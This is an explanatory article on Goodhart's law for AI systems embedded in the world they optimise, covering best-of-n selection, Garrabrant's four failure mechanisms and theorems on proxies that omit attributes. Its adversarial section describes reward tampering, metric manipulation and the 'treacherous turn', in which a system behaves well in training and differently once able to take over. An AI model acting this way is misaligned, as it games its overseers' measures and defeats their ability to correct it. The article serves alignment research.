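# Goodhart's law for an AI that is part of the world it optimises

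## What a proxy is, and what it means for an agent to be part of its world

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a worse guide once somebody uses it as a target. It began as a remark about monetary policy, and researchers in artificial intelligence now apply it to systems that search for whatever scores highest on a numerical objective. Designers can rarely write down what they want from such a system, so they give it a quantity they can compute that has so far tended to go along with what they want. The harder the system pushes that quantity up, the less it can reflect what the designers want.

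A second difficulty is that an AI system is part of the world it acts on, whereas textbook models of rational choice place the agent outside it. The system runs on a physical computer and may be able to affect the instruments and people that score it. It cannot hold a complete model of a world that contains it, and its actions can change its score in ways unrelated to what the designers want.

### From monetary targets to a general law

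The British economist Charles Goodhart presented the paper that gave the law its name at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. According to a bibliography from the Reserve Bank of Australia, which published the proceedings, the paper contains the first reference to "Goodhart's Law". The paper, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984), examined the troubled record of a new approach to monetary management that the UK authorities had adopted in 1971.

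Central banks were then beginning to set targets for the money supply to control inflation. Each country tended to choose the monetary aggregate (one way of counting the money in the economy) that had shown the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), an unsigned blog page, reproduces what reads as Goodhart's own account of the episode. The oil shock and the property boom and bust of 1973–74 would have disturbed the relations anyway, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that the authorities had picked as targets. This led Goodhart to remark that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The account describes the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

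Luck could also explain the difference between chosen and unchosen aggregates. A country that picks the aggregate with the best record so far is partly selecting for luck, so it should expect that aggregate to disappoint most, even if nobody reacts to the target.

The wording most people quote came from outside economics. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern drew on Hoskin in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and wrote the now standard sentence: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

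In the monetary case, the explanation is that the people governed by the target change their behaviour to meet it, and the authorities have a reason to make it look met. AI researchers use a broader version. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and only one of its four failure modes requires a second party with aims of its own. Here the term also covers cases where the relationship weakens, so that the goal still improves but by less than the proxy suggests, or reverses, so that further optimisation makes the goal worse.

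### True objective, proxy objective and optimisation pressure

The true objective, V, is what the designers want, whether or not anyone can write it down. The proxy objective, U, is the measurable or computable quantity they give the AI to optimise instead of V.

This section and later ones use an invented example in which a controller runs the heating, vents and lamps of a greenhouse in a cold climate. The growers want healthy crops. Crop health is V, and nobody has a formula for it. The growers instead score the controller on U, the average reading of twelve thermometers, with higher readings scoring better, because crops grew better in warmer weeks in past winters. Over the range of temperatures in the growers' records, a higher U goes with a higher V, and those records are their only reason for using U.

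Optimisation pressure is how strongly a process selects options for a high U. Manheim and Garrabrant describe it with a threshold. The optimiser accepts only states of the world in which the proxy exceeds some value c, and raising c raises the pressure. Work on language models usually describes it with best-of-n selection, which draws n candidates independently from a starting distribution, scores each with U and keeps the highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) analyses this method in detail. In the greenhouse, the controller might draw n heating schedules at random from the kind the growers used to set by hand, predict the average reading under each, and run the schedule with the highest prediction. This is the old practice when n = 1, but when n = 1,000 the chosen schedule's predicted reading is, on average, at about the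 99.9th percentile of what the old practice would have produced.

To compare selection with other methods, researchers need to measure how far the outcome has moved from where it started. They generally use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is based on how many times likelier the new process makes an outcome than the old one did. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithm of this ratio over everything the new process produces. QuantEcon's *Statistical Divergence Measures*, a lecture for economists, describes the logarithm as the information that a single draw gives for telling the two distributions apart. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a divergence of zero nats means that nothing has changed.

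For best-of-n the usual formula for the KL divergence from the starting distribution is

ln n − (n − 1)/n.

We can derive the formula by replacing each candidate's U with its rank, written as a number u between 0 and 1, so that candidates are spread evenly over that interval before selection. The highest of n ranks falls below u with probability uⁿ, so its density at u is n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 before selection. The KL divergence is then the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹) under the new density, which is ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. The average of ln u is −1/n, which gives the formula.

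Taking the best of 10 therefore amounts to about 1.4 nats, the best of 1,000 to about 5.9 and the best of a million to about 12.8. At 5.9 nats, the selected outcomes are roughly 370 times as likely as before, by geometric mean. The figure grows slowly, since each tenfold increase in n adds at most 2.3 nats.

The formula is exact only under conditions that earlier users often left unstated. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proves that it is exact when no two outputs share a score, there are infinitely many possible outputs, and the distribution function of the scores is continuous and strictly increasing. With finitely many outputs, the formula is an upper bound and can be a very loose one. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce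 the better output every time, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69 nats), however large n is. At n = 1,000 the formula gives 5.9 nats. The approximation is good when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n draws, which Beirami and colleagues express as n² times the probability of the most likely output being far below one. This tends to be true of long passages of text but not of one-word answers.

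The formula does not include V, and U enters only through its ranking of the candidates. A thousand draws move the distribution by the same 5.9 nats whether U tracks V perfectly or is unrelated to it. KL divergence measures how strong the selection was, but whether the selection helped depends on how U and V are related among the top-ranked candidates.

The other common way to apply optimisation pressure is reinforcement learning, which changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more probable. Best-of-n only filters the outputs of an unchanged model. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drift, so training maximises the average of U, minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. In the ideal solution, each output's probability is its original probability times exp(U/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A smaller β weakens the penalty and so allows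 stronger optimisation.

No instrument measures whether a chatbot's reply is helpful and honest the way a thermometer measures a greenhouse's temperature. Developers therefore collect human judgements, typically by showing people two replies and asking which is better, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the answers. As Mroueh describes the practice, the reward model is usually a language model fine-tuned on such comparisons, and it returns a single number for each reply. That number serves as U. It differs from V because people's choices between two replies on a screen are an imperfect record of what they want, and because the reward model predicts those choices imperfectly, particularly for replies unlike the ones in its training data. The usual construction also puts no upper limit on the score, so one reply can in principle earn an enormous U through error alone.

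### An agent outside its world and an agent inside it

The discussion so far applies even if the optimiser is a mathematical abstraction and the candidates are moves in a board game. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use two characters to show what changes when the optimiser is a physical thing. Alexei is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and acts on only through the controller. He is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows what each sequence of button presses would produce. He never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to improve. No screen or controller separates her from it, and her decisions are themselves facts about that world.

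Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei "dualistic" because the agent and its environment are made of different stuff and interact only through fixed channels. AIXI, a well-known mathematical ideal of a learning agent, is dualistic. Agents like Emmy are embedded. The greenhouse controller is embedded too, because the thermometers, the growers and the controller's own warm computer are all inside the greenhouse. Being embedded has three consequences for proxy objectives.

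The controller is smaller than its world, so it has to use a coarse model that is wrong somewhere. An exact forecast of the temperature would have to account for every draught and leaf, the growers' movements, and the heat from the computer, which depends on how much computation the forecast takes. Alexei can start with a list of possible games that includes the real one and rule out the others as evidence arrives, but Emmy cannot store even one complete and accurate description of her world.

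Its sensors and computer are also part of the world it acts on. Twelve thermometers measure the temperature of the air around the plants, and wires carry their readings to a program that averages them to produce the score. The heaters can physically affect every part of this process. Warm air from a vent may reach a thermometer before it reaches a plant. The computer may also warm the thermometer above it, so that a long calculation raises U slightly whatever its result. Alexei, by contrast, can affect his score only by playing.

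Finally, the controller's actions and forecasts change what it is modelling. Suppose it posts tomorrow's expected temperature by the door. The growers read that the afternoon will be stifling, so they prop the door open, and the afternoon turns out mild. To be right, a forecaster has to predict how people will respond to the forecast. The growers' records have a similar weakness, since they describe a greenhouse that people ran by hand, and the controller now runs it in its own way.

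Demski and Garrabrant divide the subject a little differently. They give an embedded agent four properties: it lacks well-defined input and output channels, is smaller than its environment, can reason about and improve itself, and is made of parts similar to those of the environment. They add that these properties are interrelated.

Every existing AI system is embedded, but for many of them the dualistic picture is still a good approximation. A chess program whose only outputs are legal moves, for example, has no practical way to tamper with the machinery that records the result. The approximation gets worse as the system has more actions available and searches through them more thoroughly. A few of the growers' old schedules may happen to blow hot air straight at the thermometers. A controller that picks a schedule at random will rarely choose one of these, but a controller that picks the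 best of 1,000 will tend to choose one, without any intention to deceive, because these schedules have the highest predicted U.

### Kinds of evidence

The literature on these two difficulties includes several kinds of work, which support different kinds of conclusion. Demski and Garrabrant describe their work as an informal survey. Conceptual analysis of this sort can show that a standard theory relies on an assumption no physical agent satisfies, or that one word covers several distinct failures. It does not show how often or how badly a given system will fail.

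A proof establishes what follows from its assumptions in every case that meets them. Several research groups had treated the best-of-n formula as an equality, and a single example with two outcomes was enough to refute that general claim. A theorem about controllers whose prediction errors follow a normal distribution holds for all such controllers, but someone still has to examine a given controller's errors to find out whether the theorem applies to it.

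A design proposal describes a mechanism that would avoid some failure if its parts worked. Writing the proposal out in detail can show which part is missing, and this is often its main value. Until someone builds the mechanism, the proposal contains only an argument about how the mechanism would behave, with no data on its behaviour.

In a controlled experiment, researchers vary the optimisation pressure and hold other things fixed, so they can attribute a change in V to the pressure. But they need a V they can measure. In language-model experiments they commonly use a stand-in, such as a second scoring function, better than the first, in place of human judgement. The growers could run identical greenhouses at n = 1, 10 and 1,000 and weigh the harvest from each, but that weight is itself a proxy for healthy crops. The result applies to V only as far as the stand-in resembles it.

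Observing systems in use can show that a failure happens under conditions nobody arranged. Identifying the cause is harder, as it was for the monetary targets of the 1970s, because an oil shock happened in the same years. Estimating how often failures happen is harder still, because people can report only the failures they notice, and they can easily miss one in which U stays high while V falls.

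## Four ways in which optimising a proxy fails

In *Goodhart Taxonomy*, Garrabrant argued that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he named regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. His later paper with Manheim gave each mechanism a small formal model and subdivided some. Regressional and extremal failures can occur whenever somebody selects options by their score. A causal failure requires somebody to act on the world to raise the score, and only an adversarial failure involves a second party. The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. More accurate thermometers would reduce the growers' regressional error but would not help a crop that wilts in the heat.

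### Regressional Goodhart

Unless U and V are identical, selecting for a high U also selects for the difference between them. Suppose the growers' score equals crop health plus an error, U = V + E, where V and E are independent and each has a standard normal distribution (mean zero, standard deviation one). The error might come from thermometers that hang in a warm corner. A schedule can score well because V is high, because E is high, or both. Since V and E have the same distribution, on average each accounts for half of any given score.

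U then has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the best of 1,000 schedules has an expected U of 3.24 × 1.41, about 4.6. Its expected V is half of that, about 2.3. Growers who read the score as a forecast of crop health will therefore overestimate crop health by about 2.3 units on average, an error they could have predicted.

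The growers were still right to choose that schedule. A V of 2.3 is better than about 99% of what the old practice produced, although selecting on V itself would have reached 3.24. Choosing from more schedules raises V further, though the shortfall also grows. The best of a million schedules has an expected U of about 6.9 and an expected V of about 3.4. Garrabrant calls this the most benign of the four effects and also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy is inexact. He advises still choosing the option with the highest proxy value, and looking for a proxy that correlates more closely with the goal. The growers can also avoid an inflated forecast by selecting with one measure and evaluating the winner with a second whose errors are independent of the first's, just as machine-learning researchers set data aside for testing.

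Decision analysts call the same effect the optimiser's curse, a name from *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006). The paper's example, reproduced in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth zero. An analyst estimates each one with an independent error of standard deviation one. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the analyst should expect the chosen option to fall 0.85 short of its estimate. Real differences between the options reduce this shortfall, but more slowly than the paper reported, which Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction attributes to a simulation error. With true values one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best option 73% of the time and should still expect a shortfall of 0.54, rather than the 0.22 originally printed.

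Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian remedy. The analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution over how good options of this kind tend to be, and pulls each estimate towards it, more strongly when the estimate is noisy. In the greenhouse example, this halves every score, which corrects the forecast but leaves the ranking unchanged, so the growers still run the same schedule.

The correction can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives an example with five options worth $10 each and five that lose $20 each. The agent's estimates have a standard deviation of $2 for the first five and $100 for the other five. The highest estimate belongs to a losing option about nine times in ten, so even this benign mechanism can lead an agent to a bad choice.

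Demski and Garrabrant originally wrote that the regressional case seems the easiest to beat, since one can "just use Bayes". They added that the calculation is often intractable and that its result can be trusted only under realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, Demski later withdrew the claim. An agent whose hypotheses are all wrong can repeatedly see that its estimates were too high, update, and still make the same error. Demski prefers to require calibration, meaning that no systematic adjustment up or down would improve the estimates. A calibrated learner cannot keep accepting overestimates of a kind it has often seen, but it may still be wrong about extreme values because it has seen few of them.

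Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law and called the result Goodhart's Curse. According to Arbital, a powerful optimiser that looks only for a high score on the proxy U tends to end up where U overestimates the true value V. The overestimate can come from a mistake in how U is defined as well as from measurement error. A more powerful optimiser can find smaller mistakes because it searches more possibilities.

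One response is to have the AI treat U as its current estimate of some target, and improve the estimate as it learns. Arbital's article uses T for the target that the designers formally specify. Learning closes the gap between U and T but not any gap between T and V, which the optimiser will now exploit. In the article's example, the designers define T by reference to human brains. Early on, the AI is unsure what T requires, so it treats human protests as evidence about T and holds back. Later it scans a brain and works out that T requires feeding people heroin. It then has nothing left to learn about T, so it ignores the protests.

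According to the article, nobody has yet given a convincing account of when the curse applies. It cites Garrabrant's observation that when U and V are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the highest U is the best strategy and will probably yield a very high V. More optimisation makes things worse only when something beyond ordinary normal error is involved.

### Extremal Goodhart

The relationship between U and V can also differ at extreme values from the one people observed at ordinary values. Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Garrabrant points out that the tallest person on record needed leg braces to walk.

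Suppose now that the thermometers are perfect and that crop health V equals the temperature score U until U reaches 2, then falls by 3 for each further unit of U. Let U follow a standard normal distribution across the old schedules. The best of 10 schedules has an expected U of about 1.5, where V is also about 1.5. The best of 10,000 has an expected U of about 3.85, where V is about 2 − 3 × 1.85 = −3.55, far worse than a schedule picked at random.

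The best of 10 is typically about 1.5, but about one time in five it exceeds 2, and these cases lower the average V to about 1.2. The table gives averages over all possible draws for both this example and the regressional one.

| Schedules compared (n) | Regressional: average U | Regressional: average V | Extremal: average U | Extremal: average V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
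| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 | −1.7 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | −3.6 |

Before any selection, the correlation between U and V is about 0.71 in the regressional example and about 0.95 in the extremal one. The extremal proxy has the better record but gives a much worse result under strong selection. Its record is misleading because only about 2% of the old schedules score above the turning point of 2. Growers with fifty weeks of data would expect about one such week and could easily dismiss it as bad luck.

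Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. In the first, which they call model insufficiency, the same relationship holds everywhere, but people have learned a simplified version of it. Suppose that growth rises by t − 0.05t², where t is the number of degrees above 15 °C, and that the growers approximate this as t. At 17 °C the approximation is off by only 0.2, which would be hard to notice among ordinary weekly variation. At 35 °C it predicts a gain of 20 when the true gain is zero.

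In the second case, a change of regime, a different process takes over beyond some boundary. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed to measure. In the greenhouse, the plants might stop taking in carbon dioxide above a certain temperature. Enough precise data from ordinary weeks could reveal the slight curve of the first case, but no amount of it would reveal a process that operates only outside the ordinary range.

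In another of Garrabrant's examples, the proxy fails because of limits on what is possible. U and V are again normal and correlated, but only points within a fixed distance of the origin can occur. At first, choosing the point with the highest U from a larger number of draws raises both U and V. With enough draws, the chosen point approaches the one with the highest possible U, where V is zero because any other value of V would use up some of the permitted distance. Similarly, a greenhouse with a fixed supply of power can reach its highest temperature only if the lamps are off.

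Garrabrant suggests choosing an option whose proxy value is high, but not so high that it leads into conditions very different from those in which people learned the proxy. He mentions regularisation (penalising extreme solutions) and quantilisation (choosing at random from the better part of a trusted set of options). Manheim, in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, adds that designers should check results against some outside standard before they move far, especially when they leave the range of their data. It is hard to know when to stop, because weak optimisation may give no sign of trouble.

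A Bayesian agent with a good enough prior would anticipate the danger. But Demski and Garrabrant doubt that anyone can rely on a prior to reveal a plan's faults when the agent has searched specifically for plans that score well under that prior. They think human judgement would fail under the same conditions, so an AI that judged exactly as people do would still have the problem.

### Causal Goodhart

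The growers' records show that crops did better in warm weeks, perhaps because sunshine both warmed the air and fed the plants. A controller that runs the heaters warms the air without adding light, so the crops do not benefit. This is an example of causal Goodhart, in which U and V are correlated but U does not cause V, so raising U directly leaves V unchanged.

Let S be the week's sunshine. Suppose that U is S plus one error and V is S plus another, that S and the two errors are independent and standard normal, and that temperature by itself has no effect on the crop. In the records, weeks with a U of 3 have an expected V of 1.5, because a warm week was probably a sunny one. If the heaters raise an average week to a U of 3, its expected V is still zero.

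Manheim and Garrabrant describe three versions, according to where the optimiser intervenes:

- It may act on a shared cause of U and V. If the controller runs the lamps at full power all winter, both temperature and crop health may improve. But every week now has much the same light, so the remaining differences in temperature come mostly from draughts and the weather outside, and choosing the warmer weeks no longer means choosing the healthier crops.
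- It may act on a link between V and U. Perhaps the growers used to close the vents whenever the crop was thriving, so that healthy crops led to warm air. A controller that closes the vents itself gets the warmth whether or not the crop is healthy.
- It may set U directly, which they call metric manipulation. Their example is a teacher who changes pupils' grades. The heaters do this in the sunshine example, and so does reward tampering, in which an AI raises its score by changing the process that produces the score.

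Garrabrant distinguishes the causal mechanism from the other three by noting that it disappears when people only select cases where U is already high, without making it high. For example, choosing among finished computer programs by their test results does not change how well the programs work. Best-of-n does not prevent causal failure in the greenhouse, because the candidates are heating schedules. The growers learned what warmth indicates from sunny weeks, but every candidate produces warmth by heating.

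Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of a causal error and considered such errors easy to avoid. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives a hypothetical example. Informative answers may tend to be both long and good, so a reward model may learn to use length as a sign of quality. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better. According to the paper, this would look much like the regressional effect in its experiments, so the shape of a curve may not be enough to identify the mechanism.

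Manheim takes causal errors more seriously than Garrabrant does. Garrabrant proposes inferring the causal structure statistically and checking that U causes V before acting on U. Manheim replies that even randomised trials do not reveal that structure reliably unless they test every combination of factors. A greenhouse with ten on/off controls has 1,024 combinations, which would take almost twenty years to test at one a week. Telling the AI to keep its impact small does not solve the problem either, because it would estimate its impact with the same mistaken model. Manheim expects these failures to appear mainly after deployment, because designers usually restrict the actions available in tests to ones whose effects they understand.

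In a comment on Demski's post, Manheim suggests scoring the system on a mixture of measures, so that at least one is a true cause of the goal. Demski answers that an optimiser unsure which of two measures is right has no particular reason to satisfy both. If pursuing only one is more efficient, it will do that and risk the other being the right one. They agree that the outcome depends on further assumptions. Manheim thinks a suitable one holds for causal mistakes, namely that acting on a true cause of the goal should raise most measures that correlate with the goal, while gaming one measure leaves the others unchanged.

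### Adversarial Goodhart

People most often have the adversarial mechanism in mind when they cite Goodhart's law, and Garrabrant considers it the main one behind the original law. Someone who selects for the proxy U gives others a reason to connect their own goals to U.

Suppose a contractor supplies the heating schedules and earns a commission on fuel. The growers will pick the schedule with the highest U, which equals V plus an error X. The contractor knows this and has a separate goal W, the amount of fuel burnt. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the contractor looks for schedules in which the product of W and X is large, which happens when both are strongly positive or both are strongly negative. The growers then discard most of the second group, because a negative X lowers U. The schedules that remain burn a lot of fuel, and their U overstates V. The contractor only needs to know how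 the growers will choose, and doesn't have to tamper with the thermometers or oppose healthy crops.

Manheim and Garrabrant treat incentives separately, calling these cases cobra effects. The name comes from a story, which they consider historically doubtful, about a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. In a cobra effect, the regulator deliberately gives the other agent a reason to raise the metric, and the agent does so in a way the regulator did not consider. If the growers paid the night staff a bonus for high readings, somebody might boil a kettle under a thermometer to raise its reading.

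Whether an AI counts as the second agent depends on whether it has a goal besides the one its designers set. Manheim and Garrabrant write the goal of an agent under incentives as its original goal plus the regulator's metric. A controller that only searches for a high U has no original goal, so its goal is the metric alone. It may still blow hot air at the thermometers, but that failure would be causal or extremal. If training has produced a system with a further goal W, and the system understands that its developers will judge it by U, then the developers are in the growers' position and the AI is in the contractor's.

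Garrabrant's main AI example is the "treacherous turn". The designers want a system that always does what people want, but they can observe only whether it does so in training, while it is too weak to take over. A system with almost any goal of its own has reason to behave well during that period and differently afterwards, so good behaviour in training stops being evidence of good behaviour later. An adversary may also arise inside a search that has no such goal itself. In Garrabrant's example, somebody who searches through complicated plans for reaching Mars might find a plan to build a superintelligence that gets them there and also kills them.

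*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses a different test, counting a failure as adversarial when the model actively manipulates the proxy. Its 2022 models were too weak to do this, and the paper warns that its results may not carry over to more capable ones. The two tests can give different results for a system that manipulates its score but has no goal beyond that score. Manheim and Garrabrant's teacher example is similarly ambiguous. They classify changing the grades as causal if the teacher sets the targets, and as adversarial if someone else does.

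The remedies here are weak. Garrabrant says keeping the metric secret may work with employees but is unlikely to work with a superintelligent adversary. His other idea is to choose a proxy so simple, and optimise it so hard, that an adversary has no room to add anything to the winning plan. Extremal failure would then probably ruin the result, and he stresses that this is not a good plan but "just all I have". Demski suggests choosing partly at random, as players do in games against opponents who would exploit a predictable choice.

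### Objections and rival classifications

The forum post *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional case is not what Goodhart described. In the regressional greenhouse example, expected V is half of U at a score of 4.6, just as it is at a score of 1. The thermometers were an imperfect measure before anyone used them as a target, and that use has not made them worse.

The post does note that correlation usually falls over a narrower range of values. In the example it falls from 0.71 among all schedules to about 0.30 among the top 1% by score. So whether the statistical relationship has collapsed depends on whether one means the correlation or the rule for predicting V from U. The critic would reserve the name Goodhart for failures beyond the unavoidable error of an imperfect proxy, but allows that people may underestimate how large that error becomes at the extremes.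 Manheim and Garrabrant partly concede the historical point, noting that nobody stated Goodhart's law or its relatives formally and that their own categories do not match the original discussions.

The post also argues that "adversarial" is too broad. Manheim, replying in a comment, agreed that this category was less clear than the others and pointed to his attempt to divide it. Manheim (2019), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, lists five kinds of failure among several agents:

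- accidental steering, where their combined actions push a system past a point that none would have reached alone
- coordination failure, where agents with compatible goals get in each other's way
- adversarial optimisation, where one agent exploits the gaps in another's model
- input spoofing and filtering, where one agent feeds another false or selected evidence
- goal co-option, where one agent takes control of the machinery another relies on

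The first two can happen without hostility. As an example of accidental steering, Manheim cites two simple pricing programs on Amazon that reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars. In the comment he also argues that every failure among several agents is ultimately one of the single-agent failures, caused by conflicting goals or poor coordination.

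The critic had also objected that the regressional and extremal categories are statistical while the adversarial one refers to agents, which makes it hard to show that the categories do not overlap or that they cover every case. By the time of the post, the critic had largely dropped this objection, having concluded that no single formalism fits the phenomenon. The taxonomy does not require the categories to be separate or exhaustive. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the forms often occur together, and Garrabrant claimed only that there were at least four.

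In *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, Mateusz uses a single vocabulary for all Goodhart failures, tracing each to a mistake about how an action, the goal and the measurement affect one another. The agent may be wrong about which things affect which, about the form of an effect, or about the size and distribution of random disturbances. Causal failures are mistakes of the first kind, and extremal failures are mistakes of the second. An adversary is treated as one more reason why the world differs from what the agent learned. This is tidier, but it leaves out the distinguishing feature of an adversary, that it changes the world in response to the agent's choice of proxy.

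Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, classifies the proxies themselves. A proxy may leave out some of the things that matter, combine the right things by too simple a formula, or measure something else that merely correlates with them. Other researchers classify by outcome. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call the law weak when over-optimising the proxy is useless for the goal and strong when it is harmful. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large errors are (the error's tail). *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) follows this approach and notes that Manheim and Garrabrant separate the cases without fully formalising the problem. Classifying by outcome helps a designer judge how much harm to expect, while Garrabrant's classification is more useful for finding out what went wrong.

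Garrabrant's scheme is a conceptual analysis and does not measure how often each kind of failure occurs. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* proposes taking existing lists of AI systems that exploited their objectives and assigning each case to one of the four categories. This would show where the categories overlap and whether any are missing. It would not show how common each kind of failure is, because the lists include only failures that people noticed.

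## Theorems on when more optimisation makes the real outcome worse

Optimising an imperfect proxy is not necessarily harmful. The forum post *Constructing Goodhart* reports that it is surprisingly hard to build a simple model in which optimising something close to the true objective gives worse results than not optimising at all. If U equals V plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, selecting for a high U still gives a better V on average than a random choice, as in the regressional greenhouse example.

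Suppose a schedule's score is U = V + E, where V is its real value and the error E is independent of V. A schedule with a higher V needs a smaller E to reach whatever score the growers demand, so it is at least as likely to pass. Selecting for U therefore cannot bring the average V below that of a schedule picked at random, whatever the distribution of E. Optimisation can do worse than picking at random only if E depends on V. Such dependence can arise when U leaves out something valuable that competes with what it measures.

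### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

*Constructing Goodhart* uses the story of Soviet factories that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails because planners judged them by the nail count. In the paper's simplified factory, the count is a good proxy for deciding how many machines to run, because adding machines affects the value of the output only through the number of nails. The count is a bad proxy for choosing a mould, because a smaller mould produces more nails but also makes them smaller.

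Even then, harm depends on the starting point. A factory with a randomly chosen mould is as likely to be making nails too big as too small, so a smaller mould might improve both number and size. The post argues that real factories rarely start with a random mould, because managers quickly adopt any change that has no drawback. These factories end up at a Pareto optimum, where no attribute, including the number of nails, can improve without another getting worse. V may still rise for a while as the number increases from that point, if the factory was making too few nails.

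*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) proves theorems about trade-offs of this kind. In its model, a state of the world is a list of L attributes, each with a lowest possible value. V and a cost function both increase with every attribute, and only states whose cost stays within a limit are feasible. U depends on fewer than L of the attributes. The AI changes the state gradually, always staying within the cost limit, until U approaches its maximum or grows without bound. The model makes no other assumption about the route the AI takes.

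Suppose the greenhouse splits ten units of power between the heaters, which get a, and the lamps, which get b, so a + b = 10. If we ignore the warmth from the lamps, the thermometer readings depend only on the heaters, and U = a. The table shows how V changes under two assumptions about how crops respond.

| Heating (a = U) | Light (b) | V = √a + √b | V = ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
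| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 3.26 | −2.30 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | falls without limit |

If the growers start with one unit of heating, the controller at first improves the crop. Past the even split it does harm, because both heat and light have diminishing returns. At nine units of heating and one of light, moving slightly more power to the heaters raises V by 0.17 per unit of heat added but lowers it by 0.5 per unit of light removed. With constant returns, this harm need not occur. For example, if V were 2a + b, moving all the power to the heaters would raise V steadily to 20.

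How bad the outcome gets depends on how much losing light can lower V before light reaches its minimum. With square roots, V is still 3.16 in a dark greenhouse, but with logarithms, no amount of heat makes up for the missing light and V falls without limit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest value there. Neth reproduces the short proof. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the AI could reduce it slightly without changing U, and use the freed resources for something U measures. U would rise, so the state could not have had the highest U.

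To prove that V falls, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need the further condition that, for any level of V, the states that respect the cost limit and reach at least that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, changing the world too much in any direction either breaks the cost limit or makes V low. Under this condition, optimising any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes V below any chosen level, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. They also prove that the guarantee fails without this condition.

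The paper's example is a system that recommends content. V is the sum of advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. If no attribute can go below zero, V is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Optimising a proxy that counts only revenue and engagement raises these two to about 7.1 each and reduces the others to zero, so V is 14.1. In the simulation, V rises at first and then drops below its starting value, whichever two attributes the proxy contains.

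One remedy in the model is for the AI to leave every omitted attribute exactly as it was, so that it can raise U only by raising V. If the greenhouse starts with two units of heating, five of light and three unused, a controller that may not change the lighting can put the unused units into heating, which raises the square-root V from 3.65 to 4.47, and then has to stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that it would be hard for an AI to protect a large and unknown set of attributes. Their other remedy is for people to replace the proxy at regular intervals, so that it always covers the attributes where a change in resources affects V most and least. Neth replies that this requires measuring every attribute and how strongly V responds to it, and that people use proxies because they cannot do that.

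### Whether the omission theorem has the right conditions

Neth argues that the compactness condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it does not guarantee that V falls in a given case. Take two attributes x and y, let V = x + y and U = x, and let the limit be 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, with neither attribute below zero. The compactness condition holds. Optimising U leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so V ends at about 4.25. That is a loss if the starting point was x = y = 3, where V = 6, but a small gain if it was x = y = 2, where V = 4.

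Compactness is too strong a condition because it rules out any V with a lower bound. Suppose we pass V through an S-shaped function that maps it into the range from 0 to 1. People's ranking of states stays the same, and a proxy optimiser makes the same choices and the same mistakes. But every feasible state now has a V above zero. The condition ignores the lower limits on the attributes, and without them the set of feasible states is unbounded and therefore not compact, so the theorem does not apply.

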